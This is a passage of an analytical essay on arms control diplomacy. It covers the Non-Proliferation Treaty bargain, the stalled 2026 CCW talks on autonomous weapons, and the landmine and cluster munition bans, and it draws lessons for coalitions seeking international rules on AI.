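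The South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia copied the idea, but only the Latin American zone has ratified promises from all five nuclear powers. The United States has signed the equivalent protocols for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia without ratifying them. The African treaty took 13 years to enter into force, because it needed 28 ratifications and had no clause like Mexico's.

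### Whether the superpowers would have acted anyway

A sceptic could say that Ireland only asked for what would have happened anyway. Neither superpower had a general policy of giving away nuclear weapons, and both feared a West German bomb. China's first nuclear test in 1964 then raised the prospect that India and Japan would follow. No small state took part in the decisive talks, which were private. A report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that French officials concluded the superpowers wanted to consolidate the world balance "under their dual control".

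The superpowers' policies were less settled than this account implies, though much of it is right. In *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, Selezneva (2025) agrees that the two articles rested on restraint each superpower had adopted on its own, but adds that this restraint was weakening by about 1960. The Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States was considering wider sharing within NATO. The United States therefore had an interest both in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in spreading them a little. Aiken's campaign kept reminding American officials of the first interest while they were still pursuing the second.

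Pressure from other countries also affected the timing. In the summer of 1965, Britain was about to present a draft treaty, and Canada had also prepared one. The head of the American arms control agency warned colleagues that failing to make a serious effort could damage relations with allies, and the United States presented its draft that August. The administration was already working on a programme, so the allies may not have caused its decision, but they gave it more reason not to delay.

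The superpowers also could not write the whole treaty alone. They could promise each other not to give warheads to other countries, but West Germany, Japan, India and Sweden might have built their own, so they needed those countries' signatures. If the two superpowers had asked everyone else to forgo nuclear weapons, they would have looked like they were protecting a monopoly. The proposal was easier to accept from Ireland, a neutral country with no nuclear weapons. Mexico and Sweden then gave the non-aligned countries some reason to see the treaty as partly theirs.

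Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on nuclear arms control, maintains in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the other states would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons without the disarmament pledge. Burr more cautiously suggests that some of them may already have decided that the treaty would make their own regions safer. We think the superpowers would probably have agreed by about 1970 not to transfer warheads, even if Aiken had never raised the subject. But a nearly universal treaty with Articles IV, VI and VII seems much less likely without the smaller states.

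### The unkept half of the bargain

The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons has worked fairly well. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 more countries had reasons to build them. Only five countries have built them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and South Africa later gave its weapons up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). But the political scientist Etel Solingen, whom the Archive cites, thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more than the treaty.

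The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals to about 85 percent below Cold War levels, but mainly through bilateral deals and their own decisions after it ended. The last of those deals, New START, has expired. The nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, sees numbers starting to rise in all the nuclear-weapon states, according to The Jakarta Post's *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (2026).

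The non-nuclear states also gave up a possible source of pressure in 1995. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers reaffirmed their disarmament commitments in return. Since then, the main formal occasion for holding the nuclear powers to Article VI has been the review conference, which meets about every five years and decides by consensus.

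The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on text saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the conference president then sought agreement at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

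The drafting was more revealing about the original bargain. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" and did not commit them to resume arms control negotiations. The United States also tried to delete a passage supporting the nuclear test ban treaty. Other states kept it in, but the document as a whole was not adopted. Afterwards Ireland, on behalf of six countries including Mexico, published a complaint about the nuclear powers' inflexibility. The same frustration had already helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

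### An AI demand on the same pattern

The nearest AI equivalent of Aiken's proposal would be a rule that keeps dangerous capabilities away from third parties. The United States and China would both suffer if a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen, or if criminals stole a model that could disable banks and power grids. A coalition could ask both governments to make developers protect model weights from theft, and to prohibit the open release of any model that an agreed test shows can help people make biological weapons. Both countries could accept these rules and keep building more powerful systems.

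Limits on self-improving AI or superintelligence are a harder request because they would restrict the two powers' own programmes. In this respect they resemble Article VI of the NPT. Experience with that treaty suggests that the great powers might agree to negotiate about such limits, but on terms that let them decide when to end the negotiations. The chances would be better if both governments came to see the technology as a danger to themselves. Their existing statements about keeping humans in control are only a small step towards that view.

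Even the easier rule faces an obstacle similar to the Multilateral Force. The United States wants its partners to adopt American AI, and several Chinese companies publish their model weights for anyone to download. A rule against all transfers would threaten both strategies. The Irish solution would be to leave ordinary sales to friendly governments out of the text and concentrate on theft, armed groups and a short list of capabilities. That might win over both powers, but it would not address misuse by the friendly governments that buy the technology.

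An unequal AI bargain might let the United States and China continue to train frontier models. Other countries would promise not to train models above a certain size, and would let inspectors check their large data centres. In return, these countries would get access to advanced models for medicine, science and public services, and the two powers would pledge to negotiate limits on their own systems.

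If the coalition learned from the NPT, it would insist on a deadline for that pledge. For example, the other countries' promise could lapse after five years unless both powers had by then admitted inspectors to their largest data centres. The threat of this would matter only if those countries could do something the great powers feared. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb in the 1960s, but few countries today could train a frontier model. The most valuable signatures would probably come from countries with capable developers or large data centres, such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

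Those countries would also give up more than the NPT's members did. Japan could renounce nuclear weapons and still build nuclear power stations, but a country that renounced frontier AI might have to buy it from foreign companies for its hospitals, factories and army. India refused to join the NPT because the treaty preserved the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and India would have at least as much reason to refuse this bargain.

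## Choosing between a consensus forum and a majority vote

Aiken could bring his proposal back to the UN General Assembly every year because no single government could veto it there. Diplomats who want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked in the CCW, where any of 128 governments can veto a proposal. Talks there began in 2014, and on 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to continue them until 2028. Any coalition that wants rules on AI will have to decide whether to accept a forum where a single government can block them.

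### What the three forums offer

The CCW has five protocols, the most recent from 2003, and a rule on autonomous weapons would become the sixth. The forum's main attraction is that the big military powers attend, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But any state can block decisions there, even on the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has turned from an aspiration into a requirement that any state can exploit. Løvold follows the talks for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

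In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and nobody has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority, though important questions of peace and security need two-thirds. Resolutions rarely bind anyone, but the Assembly can call a treaty conference or adopt a treaty's text for governments to ratify. It can also adopt a text that has failed elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later with only those three countries voting against. The United States voted for it, while Russia and China abstained.

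The remaining option is a stand-alone conference, to which a government invites the states that share its aim. The participants write their own rules, which usually let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. Canada did this after the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996. The host can keep out states that only want to obstruct, but it has to pay for the diplomacy itself, and the countries whose conduct matters most may not attend.

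None of these forums can bind a state against its will. If the CCW adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia could decline to ratify it. The veto gives Russia the further power to stop other countries from adopting a rule there that would make its conduct look illegitimate.

### From informal talks to a set of elements

CCW members put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a more formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members. Much of the outside pressure has come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons, but it does not oppose all military AI.

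In 2021 the CCW's review conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots thought this fell shockingly short. Two years later the members asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing to General Assembly diplomats, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let countries that disagreed about a treaty start drafting one.

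In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as governments commented on it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Having a common draft made it easier to count supporters. By the end of 2025, 46 states, including France and Germany, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at 76 by September 2026, after a group of African states joined. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

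The group's last session was due to end on 4 September, but the chair stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the delegates finished early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changing provisions that had wide support. The final set of elements no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, so it does less to address mistakes that engineers make years before a battle. It covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas the earlier draft covered all international law, including the human rights law that applies to police and border guards. It also omits the earlier references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the last of which would have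 helped an investigator find out why a drone had attacked an ambulance.

The final session probably did not cause all of this. Participants in January consultations had already complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

The remaining provisions still went further than what the CCW had agreed before. Russia and the United States accepted a common description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and measures on accountability. In an automatic transcript of the following week's preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria said the result was well below its expectations but "no minor feat".

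### A vote of 163 to 5

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These positions can change. In 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and India voted against it.

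The vote overstates how many governments were ready for a treaty. Voting yes carried little risk, because the resolution only sent the question back to a forum where the opponents had vetoes. Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions, lists 130 states that favour a binding agreement in general. About 100 wanted binding rules within a short time, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The 76 mentioned above were ready to negotiate on the existing text, though some did not commit to a binding result, and only about a dozen backed a one-year deadline. A coalition that leaves the CCW should therefore expect to start with far fewer than 163 members.

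### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so the Review Conference had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They left the prohibitions to the negotiators. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a version with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. This was five more days than the seven countries had requested, but the draft would come a year later.

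Russia then held up the conference over an unrelated grievance. The European Union, which attends as an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day and to end that slot if any member complained that they were being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and Britain objected too. Russia had used similar tactics before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia forced the CCW's 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally. Members cut the 2025 meeting to a single session of 31 minutes.

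Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates met informally all week instead and excluded observers. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan, but the final decision needed everyone's agreement, and the majority kept giving up wording to get it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts.

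| When | Wording of the task | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Negotiate a protocol in 2027 | (The seven states' proposal) |
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | One year |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Certainty that there would be negotiations or a new law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Most of the new rules, which would come only "where appropriate" |
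| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | The assurance that all of it would bind |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that it would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The assurance that any of it would bind |
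| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate, and to prohibit or restrict anything |

The conference adopted the last version of the mandate at about 4:30. The expert group will report back in 2028, when each member will again have a veto. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

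The verb in the mandate probably matters less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. Russia sponsored the 2019 resolution and won by 79 votes to 60 over American and European opposition, so it does not object to majority votes in principle. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva was more serious, because without it the group could work until 2028 and produce voluntary guidelines.

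The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The expert group has made some progress since 2021, but it took five years to move from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "an instrument".

### What the military powers want

Russia gave its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It argued that existing humanitarian law covers weapons that use AI, and said it had seen no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It insisted that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. We would expect this position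 from Russia because it has a veto there.

The American position is similar in substance, though diplomats described the American delegation as more cooperative. The United States prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so protect civilians. A tired or frightened soldier may indeed make worse decisions than a machine, but this argument supports rules on predictability, one of the subjects cut in September, at least as well as it supports having no new rules. A treaty might also restrict American plans. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

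Israel, which had abstained in 2023, voted against the October resolution and resisted binding rules in Geneva. India has argued in the past that a binding treaty would be premature and that the talks belong in the CCW, but it was not one of the five opponents in October.

China's position is harder to determine. In September it supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and hoped that members would agree on the next mandate by consensus. During the conference it expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. China may give up little by being open to a protocol. The definition it proposed in 2018 covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started, which few armies would want. China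 could also count on Russia and the United States to block a protocol, so its sincerity was not tested.

Several American allies also opposed strict commitments. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules, and France wanted a "hybrid document" that would be only partly binding. In a consensus forum, such governments can let Russia take the blame for blocking binding rules, whereas a majority vote would force them to take a public position.

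### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that a treaty without the main military powers may change very little. Countries such as Austria, Panama and New Zealand are unlikely to deploy large numbers of autonomous drones in battle. A treaty outside the CCW might also lose middle powers with large arms industries, including South Korea and Turkey, and with them most of the expertise needed to write workable definitions. In den Bosch argues that the CCW is valuable because it gets states with different security interests and technical abilities to deal with each other directly. The September text supports this, because even a weakened requirement for human control means more when Russia and the United States have accepted it.

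The argument for leaving a consensus forum is that the presence of the states that use the veto does not help if they never agree. The veto does not expire, and abolishing it would in practice need those states' consent. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, published by the British campaign group Article 36 after the September 2025 session, predicted that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a law, and they have since done both. A forum with voting could have settled the dispute about observers in minutes. It could also negotiate a treaty faster. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

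The General Assembly lies between these two options. Every state could take part, including those outside the CCW, some of which the Geneva conference excluded from its talks. Russia and the United States could attend and argue, but they could not stop a vote. Hostile states could still dilute the text during negotiations, and a majority that includes many half-hearted governments might let them.

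Most people involved don't seem to expect the CCW to produce a treaty soon, but they disagree about when to give up on it. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine treaty. Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects a separate process only if the next two years of talks fail and the pro-treaty states have the will to move, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Reuters attributes the idea of a new process to observers and former military officials, and names no government that has offered to host the conference a treaty would need.

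We think the pro-treaty states should keep attending the CCW but start preparing a conference now. Waiting until 2028 would give armies two more years to buy and deploy the weapons, and opponents can cite the unfinished talks as a reason not to start others. Preparation would also improve the coalition's position inside the CCW. The seven states conceded so much on the last night partly because they had no other forum. If sixty governments had already agreed to meet in, say, Vienna the following spring, the prospect of failure in Geneva would have worried the seven less and Russia more.

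Frontier AI is different because only two states, the United States and China, are indispensable to a rule on it. If the UN negotiated the rule by consensus, Russia could block a text that both had accepted. If it decided by majority vote, other countries could outvote the two but could not make them admit inspectors. A conference could instead limit the veto to the states that matter most, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority that included every country with more than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Probably only the United States and China would meet that threshold. Either could still block the rule, but no other country could do so alone.

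## Negotiating a ban without the great powers

Coalitions of states have twice taken a weapons ban out of the CCW and negotiated it among themselves, first for anti-personnel landmines and then for cluster munitions. The first effort, the Ottawa process, led to a treaty signing in fourteen months, and the second, the Oslo process, in less than two years. Each is named after the city where it began, although the final landmine talks also took place in Oslo. The organisers of the second effort copied much of the first, so comparing them helps show how much of the outcome was due to the method and how much to luck.

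### An invitation to sign within fourteen months

The CCW's review conference ended on 3 May 1996 with stricter rules on landmines but no ban. The rules defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched them, so a government could try to exempt a mine by claiming it had another main purpose. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, and Canada announced that it would host them later that year. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two Red Cross officials who took part in the later negotiations, describes what followed.

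Fifty states took part in the Ottawa conference of 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more observed. The participants could not agree on a date for a ban, and the United States opposed setting one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the delegates, and many criticised it, according to *The Ottawa Process*, an essay on lessons for campaigners. But the president of the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) all immediately endorsed the plan.

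Within weeks Austria circulated a draft treaty. A core group of governments, including Canada, Norway, Belgium, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines, began meeting informally to plan the next steps. The group also included Angola and Bosnia, which had mines in their own soil. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Members of the core group then hosted meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and Austria revised its draft as comments came in.

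Six non-governmental organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Its coordinator, Jody Williams, said it "came out of the field", from people who cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs (Williams, 1997, in *A Global Ban on Landmines*). They had concluded that they could never keep up unless governments got rid of the weapon.

The main objection to a ban was that armies needed mines. Officers at a Red Cross meeting in January 1994 had unanimously defended them as a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The Red Cross could find no public study that tested this belief, so it commissioned one from Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance. The study, ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. It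 also found that laying and maintaining minefields properly was expensive and endangered the army that did it. Officers from eight countries endorsed the conclusions.

The study was not neutral, since the Red Cross had called for a ban two years earlier, and it used only public sources. Its test was also hard for any weapon to pass, because few weapons decide a war on their own. But defence ministries had offered little evidence of their own, and after 1996 they faced opposition from a brigadier as well as from doctors.

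### The exceptions Washington wanted

The final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. A declaration in Brussels that June had set out the main elements of a ban, and only states that had endorsed it could vote. Velin (1997) counted 90 full participants and 32 observers in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes, but the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, never called a vote. Because everyone knew he could call one, he only had to judge which position had the majority.

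The United States had announced on 18 August that it would take part. It wanted to keep its mines in Korea and to delay other obligations for nine years. It also wanted to protect an anti-tank system that scattered anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank ones, and to be able to leave the treaty if attacked. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) explained that 37,000 American troops and their allies in Korea faced a million North Koreans, and that the minefields lay in a border zone without villages. He also thought it unfair that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not the American one.

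The other delegations had several reasons to refuse. African states made up about a third of the participants, and some of them had the worst mine problems in the world. They wanted an immediate ban without exceptions, and together they had enough votes to block any concession, which needed a two-thirds majority. Fairness was another reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. An exemption for self-destructing mines would have protected an expensive weapon made mainly in the United States while poor countries gave up the cheap ones they could make themselves. Delegates also expected China and Russia to stay out anyway, so weakening the treaty would have brought in only one great power.

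The American proposal on anti-tank mines was also hard to take seriously. The treaty permits anti-tank mines with "anti-handling devices", which explode if someone tampers with the mine. American negotiators suggested that an anti-personnel mine near an anti-tank mine could count as such a device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like painting the word "dog" on a cow.

Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, discussed a compromise with Clinton in a late-night phone call. The United States would have dropped all its demands except a long delay, but the ICBL and the strictest governments denounced the idea. The Americans withdrew, and on 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign. The remaining 89 participants adopted the treaty the next day. That December, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

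Under the Mine Ban Treaty, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years, except the minimum needed to train deminers. It must also clear its minefields within ten years, although the other parties can extend this deadline. No party may make reservations to the treaty. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war ends.

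One of the worst disputes was over how to check compliance. Germany wanted something close to the inspections in arms control treaties, while Mexico at first opposed verification altogether. The compromise relies on annual reports, but a majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission to a country for up to 14 days. The Red Cross had advised governments not to let verification hold up the prohibition.

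### Norway tries the method on cluster munitions

Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 left perhaps a million unexploded submunitions on the ground. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) again declined to negotiate a ban, and on the last day of their conference Norway announced it would hold its own meeting. Its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, cited the landmine ban as evidence that waiting for the major powers would take too long.

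Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania agreed to a short declaration. The *Oslo Declaration* (Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2007) committed the other 46 to conclude a treaty by 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". It did not specify which munitions those were, so a government with a stockpile could join and hope to show that its own weapons were acceptable.

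The core group was smaller this time, with Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. It wrote the drafts and held conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others wanted to keep their more modern cluster munitions, while a larger group, including Mexico, Zambia and Lebanon, wanted no exceptions to the ban.

The final conference opened on 19 May 2008 at Croke Park stadium in Dublin. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), the fullest history of the process, reports that the conference's Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates at the start that "we will adopt a Convention by the end of next week". He had little choice about the deadline because Céline Dion was giving a concert at the stadium on the second Friday evening.

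### How Dublin defined a cluster munition

O'Ceallaigh put Don MacKay, a New Zealand diplomat, in charge of the talks on the definition. MacKay asked governments that wanted an exception to explain why their weapon would not harm civilians, and asked those opposed to identify the harm it would do. He often asked Colin King, a former British army explosives expert, for a technical opinion. Several proposals failed under this questioning because the governments behind them had designed them to protect a weapon they already owned.

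A munition escapes the ban under the resulting exception only if it meets every one of five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which has two submunitions, passes. Britain's M85 fails, even though it had a self-destruct mechanism. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also fails, although its manufacturer had briefed researchers and campaigners. France also obtained an upper weight limit of 20 kilograms on the submunitions covered, which kept its runway-attack weapon outside the treaty.

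Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had proposed letting parties keep using banned weapons during transition periods. Nearly 60 delegations spoke against the idea in a single session, and it never regained support.

### Why Britain changed its mind

Of the countries at the conference, Britain was the biggest user of cluster munitions and the closest ally of the United States, as Human Rights Watch's *UK must stop clinging to cluster bombs* (2008) pointed out during the talks. Britain arrived hoping to keep two types. On 21 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said that he had told negotiators to work intensively for a ban and had asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess the remaining weapons. A week later Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including its own. By 9 June Britain had withdrawn all its cluster bombs from service, according to a government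 letter to Parliament.

Borrie suspects that the real decision came in the first week. Campaign groups, including Landmine Action and Oxfam, had kept supplying the British press with stories, and once the prime minister had publicly committed himself, walking out would have been embarrassing. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster munitions* describes Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia as "rhetorically entrapped" by their earlier acceptance of humanitarian aims. This explanation fits the other evidence, but Britain had also obtained most of what it needed to keep fighting alongside the United States.

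### Article 21

The United States did not attend the Dublin talks but put pressure on its allies. On 21 May a State Department official, Stephen Mull, warned that the draft treaty could prevent American warships from joining disaster relief, because most units carried cluster munitions. The allies worried, more realistically, that their officers might face prosecution if an American unit in the same operation used the weapons, because one clause forbade parties to "assist, encourage or induce" a prohibited act.

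Under the compromise in Article 21, parties must encourage other states to join, tell their allies about their own obligations and do their best to discourage the use of cluster munitions. In return, they may take part in military operations with non-parties that might use them. They still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone choose the munition. For example, a Canadian officer under attack could call for American artillery support, and the American battery could choose to fire cluster shells. But she could not ask for cluster shells if the choice were hers alone.

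Britain also wanted explicit permission to host American bases that stored the weapons. Many delegations objected, and the final text does not mention hosting. Because the text was ambiguous, British ministers soon contradicted each other. One said on 3 June that the United States would have to remove its stocks from British territory within eight years, and another said two days later that the treaty did not require this. Denmark saw no reason to support removal, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* (2008).

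The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' umbrella group, called Article 21 the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". The concession was probably worth making, because without it several NATO members with stockpiles to destroy might have stayed out.

### Five choices and what they cost

The table compares the two timetables. The figures for cluster munitions come mainly from the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012).

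| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| CCW fails to agree a ban | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| Launch | Ottawa, October 1996 (50 states) | Oslo, February 2007 (49) |
| Meetings on the draft | Vienna, February 1997 (111); Bonn, April (121) | Lima, May 2007 (67); Vienna, December (138) |
| Declaration that gives entry to the final talks | Brussels, June 1997 (97 of 156 present) | Wellington, February 2008 (82, with more later) |
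| Final talks | Oslo, September 1997 (90, then 89) | Dublin, May 2008 (107) |
| Signing | Ottawa, December 1997 (122) | Oslo, December 2008 (94) |
| Entry into force | March 1999, after 40 ratifications | August 2010, after 30 |

In both processes, anyone could attend the early meetings, but only governments that publicly accepted the goal could help decide the final text. This kept out states that wanted no treaty, though not states that wanted a weaker one. It also meant that many of the countries that mattered most were absent. Clinton complained that none of the major landmine producers had been in Oslo. A Danish diplomat, Bent Wigotski, made the same objection in 2008, when countries with more than 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions stayed away. Neither man had a good answer to the fact that these countries had already blocked a ban in the forum they did attend.

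The deadline created momentum and stopped opponents from winning by delay, but it also strained small delegations. The Dublin conference had only eight or nine useful working days. Several negotiations took place at once, and the informal talks on the definition had no interpretation into French or Spanish. For the first week, the talks that led to Article 21 mostly involved a small group. African and Latin American governments, many of them among the strongest supporters of a ban, had trouble following all the talks.

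A simple prohibition was easy to explain and made every request for an exception look suspicious, but it kept the United States out of the landmine treaty. The treaty also left out anti-tank mines, which kill civilians too, because many more countries would have refused to join if it had included them. The cluster munition process was less simple than its slogans suggested, since it began with a vague phrase and became strict only in the last two weeks. This may be why Britain stayed in the process, as it would probably not have joined in 2007 if it had had to accept a complete ban first.

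Field evidence was a check on what governments and manufacturers promised. Armies argued that modern submunitions rarely failed in tests, but the Red Cross insisted on looking at how they behaved in war, and there were many examples from Lebanon. Survivors made the same point in person, including Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs to a cluster munition and who spoke for the campaign at the opening in Dublin. But such evidence exists only after people have been hurt. Maslen and Herby ask whether "appalling levels of civilian death and injury" must come before every new rule, and point to the early ban on blinding lasers as a better model.

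Campaigners attended the negotiations at both conferences. In Dublin they could not vote or formally propose amendments, but they could speak, and governments often adopted their suggestions. In Oslo in 1997, at least four governments, including Canada and Australia, had gone further and put a campaigner on their delegation. Some of these campaigners represented their governments in negotiating the article on helping victims.

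This access divided the campaign. The Cluster Munition Coalition had hung a banner in its Dublin headquarters reading "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes". Its negotiators then accepted the five-condition exception, because the conditions would still ban nearly every cluster munition in service. Many of the 250 campaigners at Croke Park were furious, having spent months persuading governments to reject any exception. Two of the negotiators faced an angry meeting the next day. The coalition stayed together, but its experience suggests that campaigners who want to take part in negotiations should agree beforehand on what they would accept.

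### What an AI coalition could repeat

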